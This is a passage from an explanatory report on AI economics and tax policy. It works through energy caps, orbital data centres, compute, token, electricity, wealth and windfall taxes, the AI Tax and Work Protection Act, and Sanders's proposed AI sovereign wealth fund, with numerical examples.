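The strength of this objection depends on the limit. The IEA estimated that the United States accounted for 45 percent of data centers' electricity use in 2024 and China for 25 percent. If American use stayed constant while China's grew by 17 percent a year, China would catch up in about four years. American companies have better chips, so they might keep their lead in AI for longer, but a long moratorium would put that lead at risk.

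Reserving enough energy for people would restrict AI much less. In the previous section's example, the cap cuts data centers' energy use by 11 percent, from 900 kWh to 800. A rival country without a cap would have an advantage, but it would be small compared with the gains from better chips and software. Today the reserve would hardly restrict AI at all, because data centers use so little of the world's energy.

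A government that expected a war might find even a small disadvantage unacceptable. The two countries could agree to the same limit, and each could check the other's compliance by satellite. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez suggest pressuring other countries by banning AI chip exports to those without similar protections. The ban would affect China less as it learned to make better chips itself.

### Data centers in orbit

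Some companies hope to avoid limits on land and electricity by putting data centers in space, where solar panels can produce power almost continuously. Google plans to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for this purpose. Google estimates that launch costs would have to fall to about $200 per kilogram before orbital data centers could compete on energy costs, which it thinks could happen by the mid-2030s.

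Data centers in orbit would help protect households' energy supply, because satellites use no farmland or grid power, but they could still lower wages. Under the previous section's cap, a person could earn $100 a day because the 10 kWh an AI needed to do the same work cost that much. If AI owners could get unlimited energy in orbit for $3 per kWh and had no other costs, the person could earn only $30 a day. With energy on the ground at $2 per kWh, that would buy 15 of the 20 kWh they need.

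AI owners who moved their data centers to space would still be subject to the law. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, governments must authorize and supervise what their companies do in space, and they keep jurisdiction over the satellites they register. A country could therefore require permits for computing in orbit. Companies might try to register their satellites in a more lenient country, but few countries can launch satellites in large numbers, and rocket launches can't be kept secret.

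## Which taxes could reach the income that AI produces

Limits on data centers don't replace the wages that people lose to AI. A government needs revenue to replace them, and today it gets most of its revenue from workers. About three quarters of American federal tax revenue comes from labor, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). If AI takes over the work, this revenue shrinks just as more people need help.

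In their technical paper *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) set out a full theory of what to tax instead. They divide the future into two stages. In stage 1, AI does more and more of the work, but people still consume what the economy produces. In stage 2, AI systems also use much of the output themselves, for instance to build more data centers, so it never reaches people.

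### The most a tax on wages can raise

The theory starts with an economy whose output is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where A, K and L stand for technology, capital and labor, as before, and α is now the share of income that goes to capital. Workers get the rest, 1 − α. If the government taxes wages at a rate τ, people work less, and the amount of labor is proportional to (1−τ)^ε. The number ε measures how strongly work responds to pay. If ε is 0.5, a tax that halves take-home pay reduces work by 29 percent.

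Less work means less output, so tax revenue is proportional to

τ × (1−τ)^(ε(1−α))

Raising τ increases the first factor and shrinks the second. Revenue peaks when τ = 1/(1+ε(1−α)). Multiplying that rate by labor's share of income gives the most that a wage tax can raise, as a share of output:

(1−α) / (1+ε(1−α))

With ε at 0.5, this ceiling is 49 percent of output when capital's share is 35 percent, roughly its current level. The ceiling falls to under 10 percent when capital's share is 90 percent, even though the government then takes 95 cents of every dollar that workers earn.

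American taxes total about 25 percent of output. By this formula, taxes on wages could no longer raise that much once labor's share fell below about 29 percent. The practical limit would come much sooner, because nobody wants to set taxes at the rate that raises the most revenue. The 49 percent figure requires a tax rate of about 75 percent, which in this model shrinks the economy by more than a third.

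Korinek and Lockwood point out that AI could make the economy so much larger that a wage tax raises more dollars than before. But the share of total income that the tax raises also matters, because AI owners' incomes would have grown much faster and pushed up the price of land and energy.

### Taxing what people spend

In stage 1, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing consumption. Everyone who buys things pays such a tax, including an AI owner who has no wages. With a 25 percent sales tax, $100 of goods costs $125, so every dollar buys a fifth less, whether it came from work or from wealth. If the rate stays constant, this tax therefore has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages plus a one-time 20 percent tax on everything people already own.

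A consumption tax also doesn't reduce the return on saving. Someone with $125 can buy $100 of goods today, or invest the money at 5 percent and buy $105 of goods next year. They gain 5 percent by waiting, just as they would without the tax. A 20 percent tax on investment income would cut their return to 4 percent, leaving them with a quarter less after 30 years than at 5 percent. People would invest less, so the economy would end up with fewer factories and power stations.

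Korinek and Lockwood prove that, in their model, a government can replace any tax on the normal return to capital with a higher consumption tax in a way that hurts nobody and helps some people. The proof assumes that people can borrow and save freely. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that those who can't might lose from the change, and that group includes many of the people who most need protection from AI.

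A consumption tax helps poor people only if the government gives them the money. Suppose ten people live in an economy where nobody earns wages. One owns everything and spends $1,000 a day, and the other nine have nothing. If the government taxes consumption at 100 percent and divides the revenue equally, the owner gets $550 of goods a day and the others get $50 each. At 900 percent, the owner gets $190 and the others get $90 each. In the model, the government can keep raising the rate until everyone consumes almost the same amount, because nobody has a job to give up and the reward for investing never changes.

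Real people would start to barter, smuggle and make things at home long before that. Replacing all current American taxes with a consumption tax would already require a rate of about 37.5 percent. Korinek and Lockwood suggest taxing things that are easy to monitor, such as digital services, more heavily than things people could sell on a black market. If the government still can't raise enough, they accept some tax on the normal return to capital. A small tax of this kind barely discourages investment but moves money from rich people to poor people.

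A consumption tax would do little to restrain AI's demand for energy. An owner who spends every dollar of profit on electricity for data centers is investing, so they pay no tax. Data centers would still bid up the price of energy, and the government couldn't collect money from AI owners to help people pay for it until those owners bought something for themselves.

### Taxing rents

Taxing rents would reach some of that money sooner. In the earlier example with 1,000 kWh for sale, data centers pay $10 per kWh, and most of that goes to whoever owns the energy. If each kWh costs the owner $2 to supply, the owner would still supply it after a heavy tax on the other $8. Korinek and Lockwood list land, radio frequencies, satellite orbits, mineral deposits and datasets that nobody can recreate as possible sources of rent in an AI economy. AI companies with little competition could also earn rents.

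The hard part of taxing rent is separating it from the normal return, which a cash-flow tax does automatically in theory. Suppose the rate is 50 percent and a company spends $100 million on a data center. The government immediately pays back $50 million, then takes half of whatever the data center brings in. If the data center brings in $110 million after a year, it has earned the 10 percent return that investors require. The government gets $55 million, which is the normal return on its own $50 million, and takes none of the normal return on the company's share. If the data center brings in $140 million, the government gets $70 million, including half of the $30 million in rent.

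This only works if the government also shares the losses when a project fails, which few treasuries would want to do. High profits can also be misleading. If five companies each risk $100 million on a new kind of AI and one succeeds, its large profit may be no more than investors needed to justify the risk.

Rents from nature are also fairly small for now. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites research showing that land and other natural resources earn less than 5 percent of all income, a share that has not grown much. The share would grow if AI owners bid up the prices of land and energy. A tax on these rents would then raise the most money when people needed it most, without the government having to predict anything.

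### When the output never reaches people

Stage 2 begins when most of AI's income is reinvested in more AI, either by the machines themselves or by a few owners who already have everything they want. A consumption tax then raises little, because there is little consumption to tax.

Korinek and Lockwood compare the government's problem to harvesting a tree that is still growing. Suppose AI systems own all the capital, K. Over a year, after the AI has spent some of its resources on its own purposes, each dollar of capital becomes G dollars. The government takes a fraction τ of the total and gives it to people, so their consumption is

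c = τ × G × K

and the AI starts the next year with (1−τ) × G × K.

People care about next year a little less than about this year. The number β is the weight they give to next year's consumption, and economists often put it at about 0.96. Korinek and Lockwood measure how well off people are in each year by the logarithm of their consumption, which means that an extra 10 percent is worth the same to them whether they are rich or poor. After t years, the AI's capital has grown by a factor of ((1−τ)G)^t. The part of people's well-being in year t that depends on the tax is therefore

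ln τ + t × ln(1−τ)

Adding up all future years, each with its weight β^t, gives

ln τ / (1−β) + β × ln(1−τ) / (1−β)²

The first term is the benefit of taking a larger share every year, and the second is the cost of slower growth. The total is highest when one more bit of tax adds as much to the first as it subtracts from the second:

1/τ = β / ((1−β)(1−τ))

which simplifies to τ = 1 − β. If β is 0.96, the best tax is 4 percent a year.

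A 4 percent yearly tax on all AI capital, including that year's growth, can take a large part of the profit. Suppose AI capital is $100,000 per person and grows by 20 percent a year before tax. The tax takes 4 percent of $120,000, or $4,800 per person, which is about a quarter of that year's growth. The amount it raises then grows by about 15 percent a year. A 15 percent tax would raise $18,000 per person in the first year, but that amount would grow by only 2 percent a year. After 11 years, the 4 percent tax would raise more each year.

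But if people need $10,000 a year to survive during those 11 years, a payment of $4,800 is far too little, and a promise of riches later doesn't help. The formula doesn't account for this because it contains no subsistence level. In this example, 4 percent is enough to live on only once AI capital reaches about $208,000 per person.

Korinek and Lockwood also give a version for people who are less willing to go short now in exchange for plenty later:

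τ = 1 − β^σ × G^(σ−1)

Here σ measures how willing people are to shift consumption from one year to another, and σ = 1 gives the original formula. Economists usually estimate that σ is below 1. If σ is 0.5 and AI capital grows by 20 percent a year, the best tax is about 11 percent, which in the example pays about $12,700 in the first year. The tax should be higher if AI grows faster, because people will be so much richer later that it makes little sense to put off consumption. If AI capital doubled every year, the rate would be 31 percent.

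Both formulas assume that AI can keep growing without running short of any resource. If it needs the same land and energy as people, letting it grow also enriches a competitor for them, which weakens the case for a low tax. Both formulas also assume that the AI pays the tax without hiding its capital, moving it abroad or resisting. In this model, a higher tax doesn't change how much the AI spends on itself.

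Governments already tax companies, so they have some of what they need to tax other entities that aren't people. But today's corporate taxes let companies deduct interest and the cost of equipment, which roughly exempts the normal return on investment. A company that spent everything it earned on new data centers might report little taxable profit for years. A stage 2 tax would have to cover all the resources such a company accumulated.

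### Why economists dislike compute taxes

A compute tax would be one way to tax the income that AI produces. Korinek and Lockwood advise against using it heavily before stage 2 because of production efficiency, a principle that the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees established in 1971. The principle holds that a government that can tax what people buy should not interfere with how businesses make it.

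Suppose a drug company can test a molecule with $100 of compute or $115 of chemists' time, so it uses compute. A 20 percent compute tax raises the cost of compute to $120, and the company hires the chemists instead. The government collects nothing, and the economy loses $15 because chemists who could have produced $115 of something else are doing work that a machine could do for $100. If the government taxed the finished drug instead, the company would keep using compute and the government would collect revenue.

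The cost also spreads, because companies that use AI sell to other companies. Korinek and Lockwood compare a compute tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". (Korinek has an unpaid seat on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, which he says had no influence on the analysis.)

Brian Albrecht goes further in Economic Forces and argues that a compute tax is a bad idea whatever the rate. He doubts that a law could define AI compute. He also argues that data center owners would respond to a tax by building fewer data centers, and that workers would then pay for it through lower wages. He even considers a subsidy, since each company that builds or uses AI teaches others how to do it better, but he doubts anyone knows how to design one well.

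Albrecht's argument about wages depends on what the compute does. Taxing a machine that makes a chemist more productive lowers what the chemist can earn, but taxing one that does the chemist's whole job raises it. In the example, chemists could charge no more than $100 for the test before the tax and can charge up to $120 after it. The more completely AI replaces people, the less Albrecht's objection applies, though everyone who buys the drug still pays more for it.

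Albrecht's argument about revenue is stronger. The IEA forecasts that five large technology companies will spend around $700 billion on capital investments in 2026. A 10 percent tax on all of that would raise about $200 a year per American, and less if the companies cut their spending or moved some of it abroad. Paying every American $100 a month would require a rate of nearly 60 percent. Korinek told the *Wall Street Journal* that a compute tax would raise only "a little bit of money". But both economists are describing today's economy. If AI owners received most of the income, compute would be one of the largest things a government could tax.

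### When taxing AI can help workers

The $15 loss in the drug example depends on the chemists having other work available. If AI has already taken their other jobs, hiring them costs the economy very little and frees $100 of compute for another use.

Korinek and Stiglitz make a broader case for taxing some kinds of AI in a 2025 paper that Korinek and Lockwood summarize. They argue that a company that automates a job doesn't count the harm it does to the wages of similar workers elsewhere. This harm matters because compensating those workers through taxes and redistribution is costly and politically difficult. It can therefore be worth losing some output to steer inventors from machines that replace workers toward tools that make workers more productive.

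Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering technology toward better tools for workers no longer helps much once AI has made most labor nearly worthless. A government could still steer technology toward making necessities cheaper.

The current tax system favors machines over workers. Albrecht cites the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who points out that a company with 1,000 workers pays more tax than one that earns the same revenue with 1,000 machines. Albrecht would fix this imbalance before creating a new tax on machines. Cutting payroll taxes would do that without making compute more expensive, but the government would need to replace the lost revenue.

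In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), the case for taxing AI depends on which workers it hurts. The paper studies an economy with cognitive workers, such as programmers, and manual workers, such as plumbers, and finds that the government should subsidize AI at first and start taxing it once cognitive workers begin to consider manual jobs.

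AI can make redistribution easier if it lowers the pay of higher-paid workers, because a government can see what people earn but not what they could earn. Suppose programmers make $50 an hour, plumbers make $25, and the government supports anyone who earns $1,000 a week or less. A plumber earns $1,000 in 40 hours. A programmer could earn it in 20 hours, take the rest of the week off and collect the same support, which limits how generous the government can be. If AI pushes programmers' pay down to $40 an hour, they would have to work 25 hours to earn $1,000. Cutting their hours to get the support becomes less attractive, so the government can help plumbers more.

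Now suppose AI has pushed programmers' pay down to $15 an hour, so that they are the ones who need help. They earn $600 in a 40-hour week, which a plumber could earn in 24 hours. If AI cuts programmers' pay further, to $10 an hour, a plumber could match their income in 16 hours. In this case, more AI makes it harder to help programmers, so the government should tax AI.

Growiec and colleagues find that a universal basic income would not change this result. But they don't calculate how high the tax should be or when the turning point will come. The argument also depends on the gap between the two kinds of worker, so it is less useful if robots can also do jobs like plumbing.

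### Taxing tokens where people use them

A token tax falls on AI's output instead of its chips. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes adding a percentage to the price that AI companies charge for tokens. At a 10 percent rate, a company that sells $1 of tokens owes the government 10 cents.

The customer's country would collect the tax. If an American company runs a model in Iceland for a customer in Argentina, Argentina would get the money. This has two advantages over a compute tax. Companies couldn't avoid it by moving their data centers, and countries with no AI companies would still get some revenue. It also partly answers Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who warns in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) that if America taxes AI, "it goes elsewhere". A company that moved its data centers to Canada would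 still owe the tax for serving American customers.

AI companies already count tokens to bill for them, but a tax on tokens would give them a reason to report fewer. They can split the same text into tokens in different ways, and many models produce reasoning that the customer never sees. Irwin and colleagues want cloud companies, which run the models on their own computers, to check the counts. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount for each type of model, and as a last resort auditors would look inside the company's systems. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet made the first two methods work reliably. A business that runs a free model on its own chips would escape all three unless the government kept track of the chips.

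They prefer a token tax to a tax on calculations partly because it would be more stable. If a company finds a way to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the calculations, a tax on calculations falls by half, while a token tax stays the same. But this is true only of a fixed charge per token, and they propose a percentage of the price, which would fall as tokens got cheaper. A fixed charge would instead grow relative to the price. The price of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold, so a fixed charge that began at 10 percent of the price would have ended up at 28 times the price.

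Irwin and colleagues would apply a token tax only to final consumers, as Korinek and Lockwood also recommend. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe would pay the tax, but an insurance company that replaces its claims department with AI would not. This preserves production efficiency, and the government can still tax the insurance. But the token tax would then do almost nothing to discourage companies from replacing workers, which is one of the main reasons people want it. Albrecht remarks that exempting businesses makes a token tax an ordinary sales tax on AI services.

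In their survey of policies, Growiec and colleagues rank a token tax as the least effective way to reduce inequality in the long run. Once a model exists, anyone who owns it can copy it at almost no cost, while chips and robots remain scarce. They therefore expect nearly all income to go to the owners of chips and robots, leaving very little for a tax on AI software to collect. A real token tax would collect more than this, because the price of a token has to cover the cost of the chips that produced it. Even so, a government that wanted to tax this income would do better to tax the chips or their owners.

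### Taxing data centers' electricity

Electricity is easier to measure than tokens. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed a federal one. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists an electricity tax as an option, alongside taxes on data centers' water, emissions and computer equipment.

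Faivre and Cen note that a tax on the electricity a data center uses encourages it to use less, while a tax on the power it reserves encourages more predictable demand. Taxing reservations could help in PJM's territory, where customers have been paying for data centers that don't exist yet. Companies could avoid either tax by building elsewhere.

An electricity tax is a tax on an input, so the production efficiency objection applies to it too. The objection is weaker when energy is scarce and its supply is hard to expand. In the 1,000 kWh example, the $5 tax on AI's energy use came out of the energy sellers' rent. If companies can easily build more power stations, the tax mostly discourages them from building stations to supply data centers, and the economy loses what that electricity would have produced.

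An electricity tax would need a very high rate to replace lost wages. At the rate American data centers used electricity in 2025, each cent of tax per kWh would raise about $2.6 billion a year, or less than $8 per American. Paying every American $100 a month would take a tax of about $1.60 per kWh, roughly 16 times what the electricity costs. An electricity tax is therefore better suited to limiting AI's demand for energy than to supporting people who have lost their jobs.

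| Tax | Discourages replacing workers | Holds down AI's demand for energy | Avoidable by moving data centers abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute tax | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tax on data centers' electricity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Token tax on all users | Yes | Somewhat | No |
| Token tax on consumers only | Hardly | A little | No |
| General consumption tax | No | Hardly | No |

### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

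The most detailed token tax before Congress is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced on August 6. It went to two House committees. Casar wrote in The American Prospect that he wants an AI tax to slow job losses and pay for new jobs.

A proposed bill would make AI companies pay the larger of 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their revenue from AI services and certain deals with affiliated companies, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. These rates apply when unemployment is 5 percent or less, and they rise as unemployment does. PolicyRisk reports that the bill measures unemployment using U-4, which also counts people who have given up looking for work because they think there is none.

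Although the bill is known for taxing tokens, most companies would probably pay the tax on revenue. A company that sells $1 billion of tokens at their market value would owe $20 million under the token formula and $30 million under the revenue formula. The token formula raises more only when the tokens are worth more than 1.5 times what the company earns from AI, as they might be if it gave most of them away. This keeps a company from avoiding the tax by offering its AI for free and making its money from advertising.

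The bill doesn't follow Korinek and Lockwood's advice to tax only consumers. When a company uses a freely available model to cut its workforce costs, that company pays the tax, according to the Office of Rep. Casar. At these rates, this would discourage layoffs only slightly. An AI system that does a $60,000 job for $10,000 would cost $10,300 after the tax, still far less than the worker. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because a company could say it had bought the AI to improve its service and that the layoffs were a coincidence.

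The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration within the Department of Labor, which would give grants to states, cities, tribes, unions, nonprofits and schools to create jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Up to a fifth of the fund each year could pay for training. A million jobs at $40,000 each would cost $40 billion a year. To cover that with a 3 percent tax, AI companies would need about $1.3 trillion in taxable revenue. The higher rates would help if unemployment rose.

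Creating jobs is not obviously better than giving people the money. Korinek and Lockwood cite earlier research by Korinek, which found that the government should make people work for their payments only if work has benefits that people overlook, such as friendships, a daily routine or a more stable society. Otherwise people are better off choosing for themselves whether to work. But caring for children and old people offers plenty of useful work, and voters may be more willing to pay for jobs than for cash.

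Tying the tax to unemployment would raise it when people lose their jobs, without waiting for Congress. But the tax would also rise in a recession that had nothing to do with AI. And it might not rise in the situation the earlier models warn about, where people keep their jobs but their pay buys less and less energy and land. Unemployment might then stay below 5 percent, which would keep the tax at its lowest rate.

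## Taxes on AI owners and public shares in AI companies

Taxes on chips, tokens and electricity affect AI owners only through what their companies use or sell. A government can also tax the owners' profits and wealth directly, or take shares in their companies for the public.

### Who owns AI, and what they pay now

Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX) pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. Five much larger companies make big profits from chips, cloud computing and products that include AI. Together they received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

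That total comes from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a research group that favors higher taxes on corporations. The total matches the company figures in ITEP's *Six Companies Reaped Record-Setting $83 Billion in Federal Tax Breaks Last Year* (2026). A tax break here is the difference between what a company paid and the standard 21 percent of its American profits. The market values below come from IBTimes UK's *Disney and Tesla Among 88 Major US Firms* and are as of April 23, 2026.

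| Company | Market value | Federal tax break, 2025 | Federal tax as a share of US profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $4.95 trillion | $6.8 billion | — |
| Alphabet | $4.09 trillion | $18.4 billion | 7.9% |
| Microsoft | $3.11 trillion | $18.7 billion | 2.4% |
| Amazon | $2.75 trillion | $17.4 billion | 1.4% |
| Meta | $1.68 trillion | $13.7 billion | 3.6% |

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla together paid 4.9 percent of their $315 billion in American profits in tax, according to *Four Big Tech Companies Avoid $51 Billion in Taxes* (Gardner, 2026). Amazon's federal income tax bill fell from $9 billion in 2024 to $1.2 billion in 2025, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren that Thomson Reuters describes.

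Some of this tax is only delayed. Since 2025, a permanent rule has let American companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it, instead of spreading the deduction over the equipment's life. A company that buys $100 million of chips saves $21 million in tax right away, but has nothing left to deduct for those chips in later years. The company can keep delaying the tax as long as it buys more chips each year.

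Anyone with shares in AI companies is an AI owner, including people who hold a few through a retirement account. But most shares belong to a small part of the population. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and about 42 percent held no shares in 2022. Private startups have even fewer owners.

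### Taxing profits and capital gains

Most of the income of the richest owners never appears on a tax return. Suppose a founder's shares rise from $100 million to $1.1 billion. The founder would owe up to $238 million in federal tax on the gain after selling them, so the founder keeps them and borrows money to live on. When the founder dies, the heirs can sell the shares without paying income tax on the $1 billion gain, though estate tax may be due.

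Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, describe several ways to change how investment gains are taxed. Senator Ron Wyden's Billionaires Income Tax Act would tax gains on publicly traded shares every year, whether or not the owner sells. Owners of assets that are hard to value, such as shares in a private AI company, could wait to pay until they sell, but would then pay extra to cancel the benefit of waiting. Other proposals would tax gains at the same rates as wages, or tax them when the owner dies. Wamhoff and colleagues expect legal and technical problems with all of these, so they also want a stronger corporate income tax, which collects money before it reaches shareholders.

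Another proposal is to end the immediate tax deduction for equipment, because it favors machines over workers. A company that buys a $500,000 machine can deduct the whole cost at once, even if it pays for the machine over ten years. If it pays a worker $500,000 over ten years, it must spread the deduction over those years.

The immediate deduction does have the advantage, though, of making the corporate tax resemble the cash-flow tax described in the previous section, which exempts the normal return on an investment and collects part of the rent. Raising the tax rate while keeping the deduction would take more from unusually profitable AI companies without discouraging much ordinary investment. For this to work, Congress would have to limit interest deductions. A company that borrows to buy chips can now deduct much of the interest as well as the cost of the chips, which can turn the tax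 into a subsidy.

A higher tax on profits wouldn't slow automation. Suppose a company can make $8 million a year with its current workers or $10 million by replacing them with AI. After a 30 percent tax, it would keep $5.6 million or $7 million, so it would still replace them. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) proves this for a model with many competing companies, and finds that this remains true if the government gives the revenue to workers.

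A profit tax also raises little money if AI companies make little profit. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), competition eventually pushes the return on AI investment down to the minimum that investors will accept. A company can still charge more than its costs, and so owe more tax, if nobody else has a model as good. The simulation assumes, for illustration, that such companies earn an extra 25 percent on top of the value their AI adds. If several companies offer equally good models, most of the gains will go to their customers and to the owners of scarce land and energy.

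### Windfall taxes and wealth taxes

A windfall tax applies only to profits above some normal level. In the first section's example, a data center needs a 10 percent return to attract investors and earns 40 percent. A 50 percent windfall tax would take 15 of the extra 30 points. Like other taxes on rent, it has the weakness that high profits at one company may only make up for investors' losses at others.

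Governments have taxed energy producers' windfalls, which could matter more than taxing AI companies' profits if energy runs short. After gas shortages pushed up electricity prices in 2022, Britain imposed a 45 percent levy on what large generators earned from selling power above £75 per megawatt-hour. It later exempted new renewable power stations to avoid discouraging companies from building them. In the example with 1,000 kWh for sale at $10 each, suppose a kWh costs $2 to supply. A 45 percent levy on revenue above that cost would raise $3,600 a day, more than three times what the government needs to pay ten people $100 each.

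An annual wealth tax applies to everything a person owns, so it reaches gains on assets the owner hasn't sold. Warren has called for one in response to AI, according to Fortune (2026). A 2 percent wealth tax takes 40 percent of the income from investments that return 5 percent a year, but only 10 percent if AI raises returns to 20 percent. A rate that seems high today might therefore be low in a fast-growing economy.

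Trammell and Patel want a tax that rises with wealth because rich people usually save more of their income and can make investments closed to everyone else. Suppose one family's wealth grows by 8 percent a year and another's by 5 percent. After 50 years, the first family's wealth will have multiplied by about four times as much as the second's. Taxing only the faster-growing fortune at a little under 3 percent a year would make both grow at the same rate.

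They see a particularly strong case for taxing large inheritances. People would have spent about half of the money they leave behind if they had lived longer. Taxing inheritances therefore does less to discourage saving than taxing the living does.

The law professor Hemel (2024) argues in *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History* that the best tax on capital depends on whether people have already decided how much to save. Before anyone has saved, the best rate is zero, according to a well-known theorem. A surprise one-time tax on existing wealth is attractive because it can't change savings decisions people have already made. But people who have seen one such tax may expect another, and save less or move their money.

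### Sanders's 50 percent share tax

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 18, 2026. It would take half the stock of the largest AI companies and put it in a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns go to the public. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

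The tax would apply to any company that takes in at least $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics. According to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, AI services include developing or selling a model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The commerce secretary would adjust that amount every year.

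Companies would have 90 days to hand over the shares. Suppose a company has a billion shares worth $100 each. It could issue another billion and give them to the fund, which would then own half the company. Each share would be worth $50. The company would keep its cash and nobody would have to sell anything, but existing shareholders, including ordinary people with retirement savings, would lose half the value of their investment.

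Paying in shares avoids one of the main problems with a wealth tax. To collect 5 percent of a private company's value in cash, the government has to know what the company is worth, and the owners have to find the money. If the tax is paid in shares, the government can take a set percentage of the company without valuing it, and the owners don't have to raise cash.

The bill would also make companies separate their AI business from everything else within 90 days, so that the public gets a share of only the AI part. The two parts could not own shares in each other, lend to each other or have the same directors. Separating them would be extremely difficult for a company like Alphabet, which uses AI throughout its search engine and runs both on the same data centers.

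A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares. The president would nominate the members from a list Congress provides, and the Senate would confirm them. According to *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, Sanders's summary of the bill, the members would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and the fund's finances. These aims could conflict, because a commission that blocked layoffs or new data centers to protect workers might reduce the profits that pay for everyone's dividend.

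Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the government could not regulate AI companies neutrally while owning half of them. According to Leddy, he also argues that the funds in Alaska and Norway are poor models because they invest money from oil that the government already owned or controlled. Sanders answers that AI companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge, so the public has a claim on them too.

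Every new AI company would owe Sanders's "one-time" tax soon after reaching $200 million in sales. Suppose investors put $100 million into a startup and need a 10 percent return. Without the tax, the company has to be worth $110 million after a year. If it then has to give away half its shares, it has to be worth $220 million. The bill would therefore discourage new AI companies much more than it would shrink existing ones, which have already built their data centers. A cash-flow tax would not discourage startups in this way, because the government would also pay part of their costs.

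### What the fund could pay each person

Sanders expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion. It would pay out 5 percent of its value each year, partly as direct payments and partly through spending on things like health care and housing. If the entire payout went to direct payments, each of about 340 million Americans would get $1,030 a year.

The five companies in the table above were worth $16.6 trillion in April. The next table shows what a fund that owned half of their AI business could pay. The table leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX and other AI companies. Each additional $1 trillion of AI business would add about $74 per person at a 5 percent payout.

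| Part of the five companies' value that counts as AI | Value of the fund | Yearly payment, 5% payout | Yearly payment, 1% payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | $4.1 trillion | $610 | $120 |
| All | $8.3 trillion | $1,220 | $240 |

The 1 percent column may be more realistic at first. Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. In recent years, the largest technology companies have paid annual dividends of less than 1 percent of their market value. For a $7 trillion fund to receive $350 billion, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends, since the other shareholders would receive the same amount. That is about what the IEA expects five large technology companies to spend on capital investments in 2026. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable.

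Letting the fund sell some shares would solve this. If share prices rose by 10 percent a year, the fund could sell 5 percent of its holdings each year and still grow in value.

Even $1,220 a year is only about $100 a month. To pay everyone $10,000 a year at 5 percent, a fund would need $68 trillion. AI companies would have to be worth $136 trillion, about eight times what the five companies were worth in April. They might be worth that much if AI became valuable enough to take most people's jobs. Like a cap on AI's energy use, the fund adjusts partly by itself, since payments rise with AI companies' profits without any new law.

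But payments from the fund might not keep up with the price of necessities. In the 1,000 kWh example, nearly all the gains go to whoever owns the energy, so half of the AI companies' shares would be worth very little. To protect people in this case, the fund would also need to own land and shares in energy companies.

### Smaller stakes and voluntary promises

Before Sanders, the law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz proposed that AI companies pay tax in shares. Their article "Sharing the Algorithm", which they discuss in the Tax Notes podcast episode *Taxing Generative AI*, describes several ways to arrange the payment, so their proposal leaves more room for choice than Sanders's. In *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) call a tax the best way to secure "the public's standing as a co-owner of AI".

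A share tax could be much more gradual than Sanders's. If a company issued enough new shares each year to give the public 2 percent of what private shareholders still owned, the public would own 18 percent of the company after ten years and half after about 34. Investors would lose less at once, and the government would have time to learn how to manage its stake. However, the fund might be small when people needed it.

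Trammell would rather have the government raise money with a broad tax and buy shares on the market. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, he said he hoped no populist proposal would "expropriate some particular company that everyone happens to know about". His approach would spare AI startups a special tax, but it would cost much more upfront. Buying $7 trillion of shares would take more than the federal government collects in a year.

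The government could also give shares to individuals. The economist Alex Imas, who took part in the same interview, worries that people who depend on a government check are at the mercy of whoever is in power. Someone who owns shares has property rights, which a new government would find harder to take away than a benefit. But people could sell their shares and be left with nothing, as Korinek and Stiglitz fear would happen with land. Imas sees another problem in deciding which shares to give people, since the company that leads in AI now may later fall behind.

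AI companies have themselves supported public funds. OpenAI has proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and Anthropic has suggested national funds that own stakes in AI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also said taxes on AI companies or higher capital gains taxes could pay for a universal basic income. President Trump said in June that he would meet AI companies to discuss giving the public "pieces" of them, but none of these statements requires a company to hand over anything.

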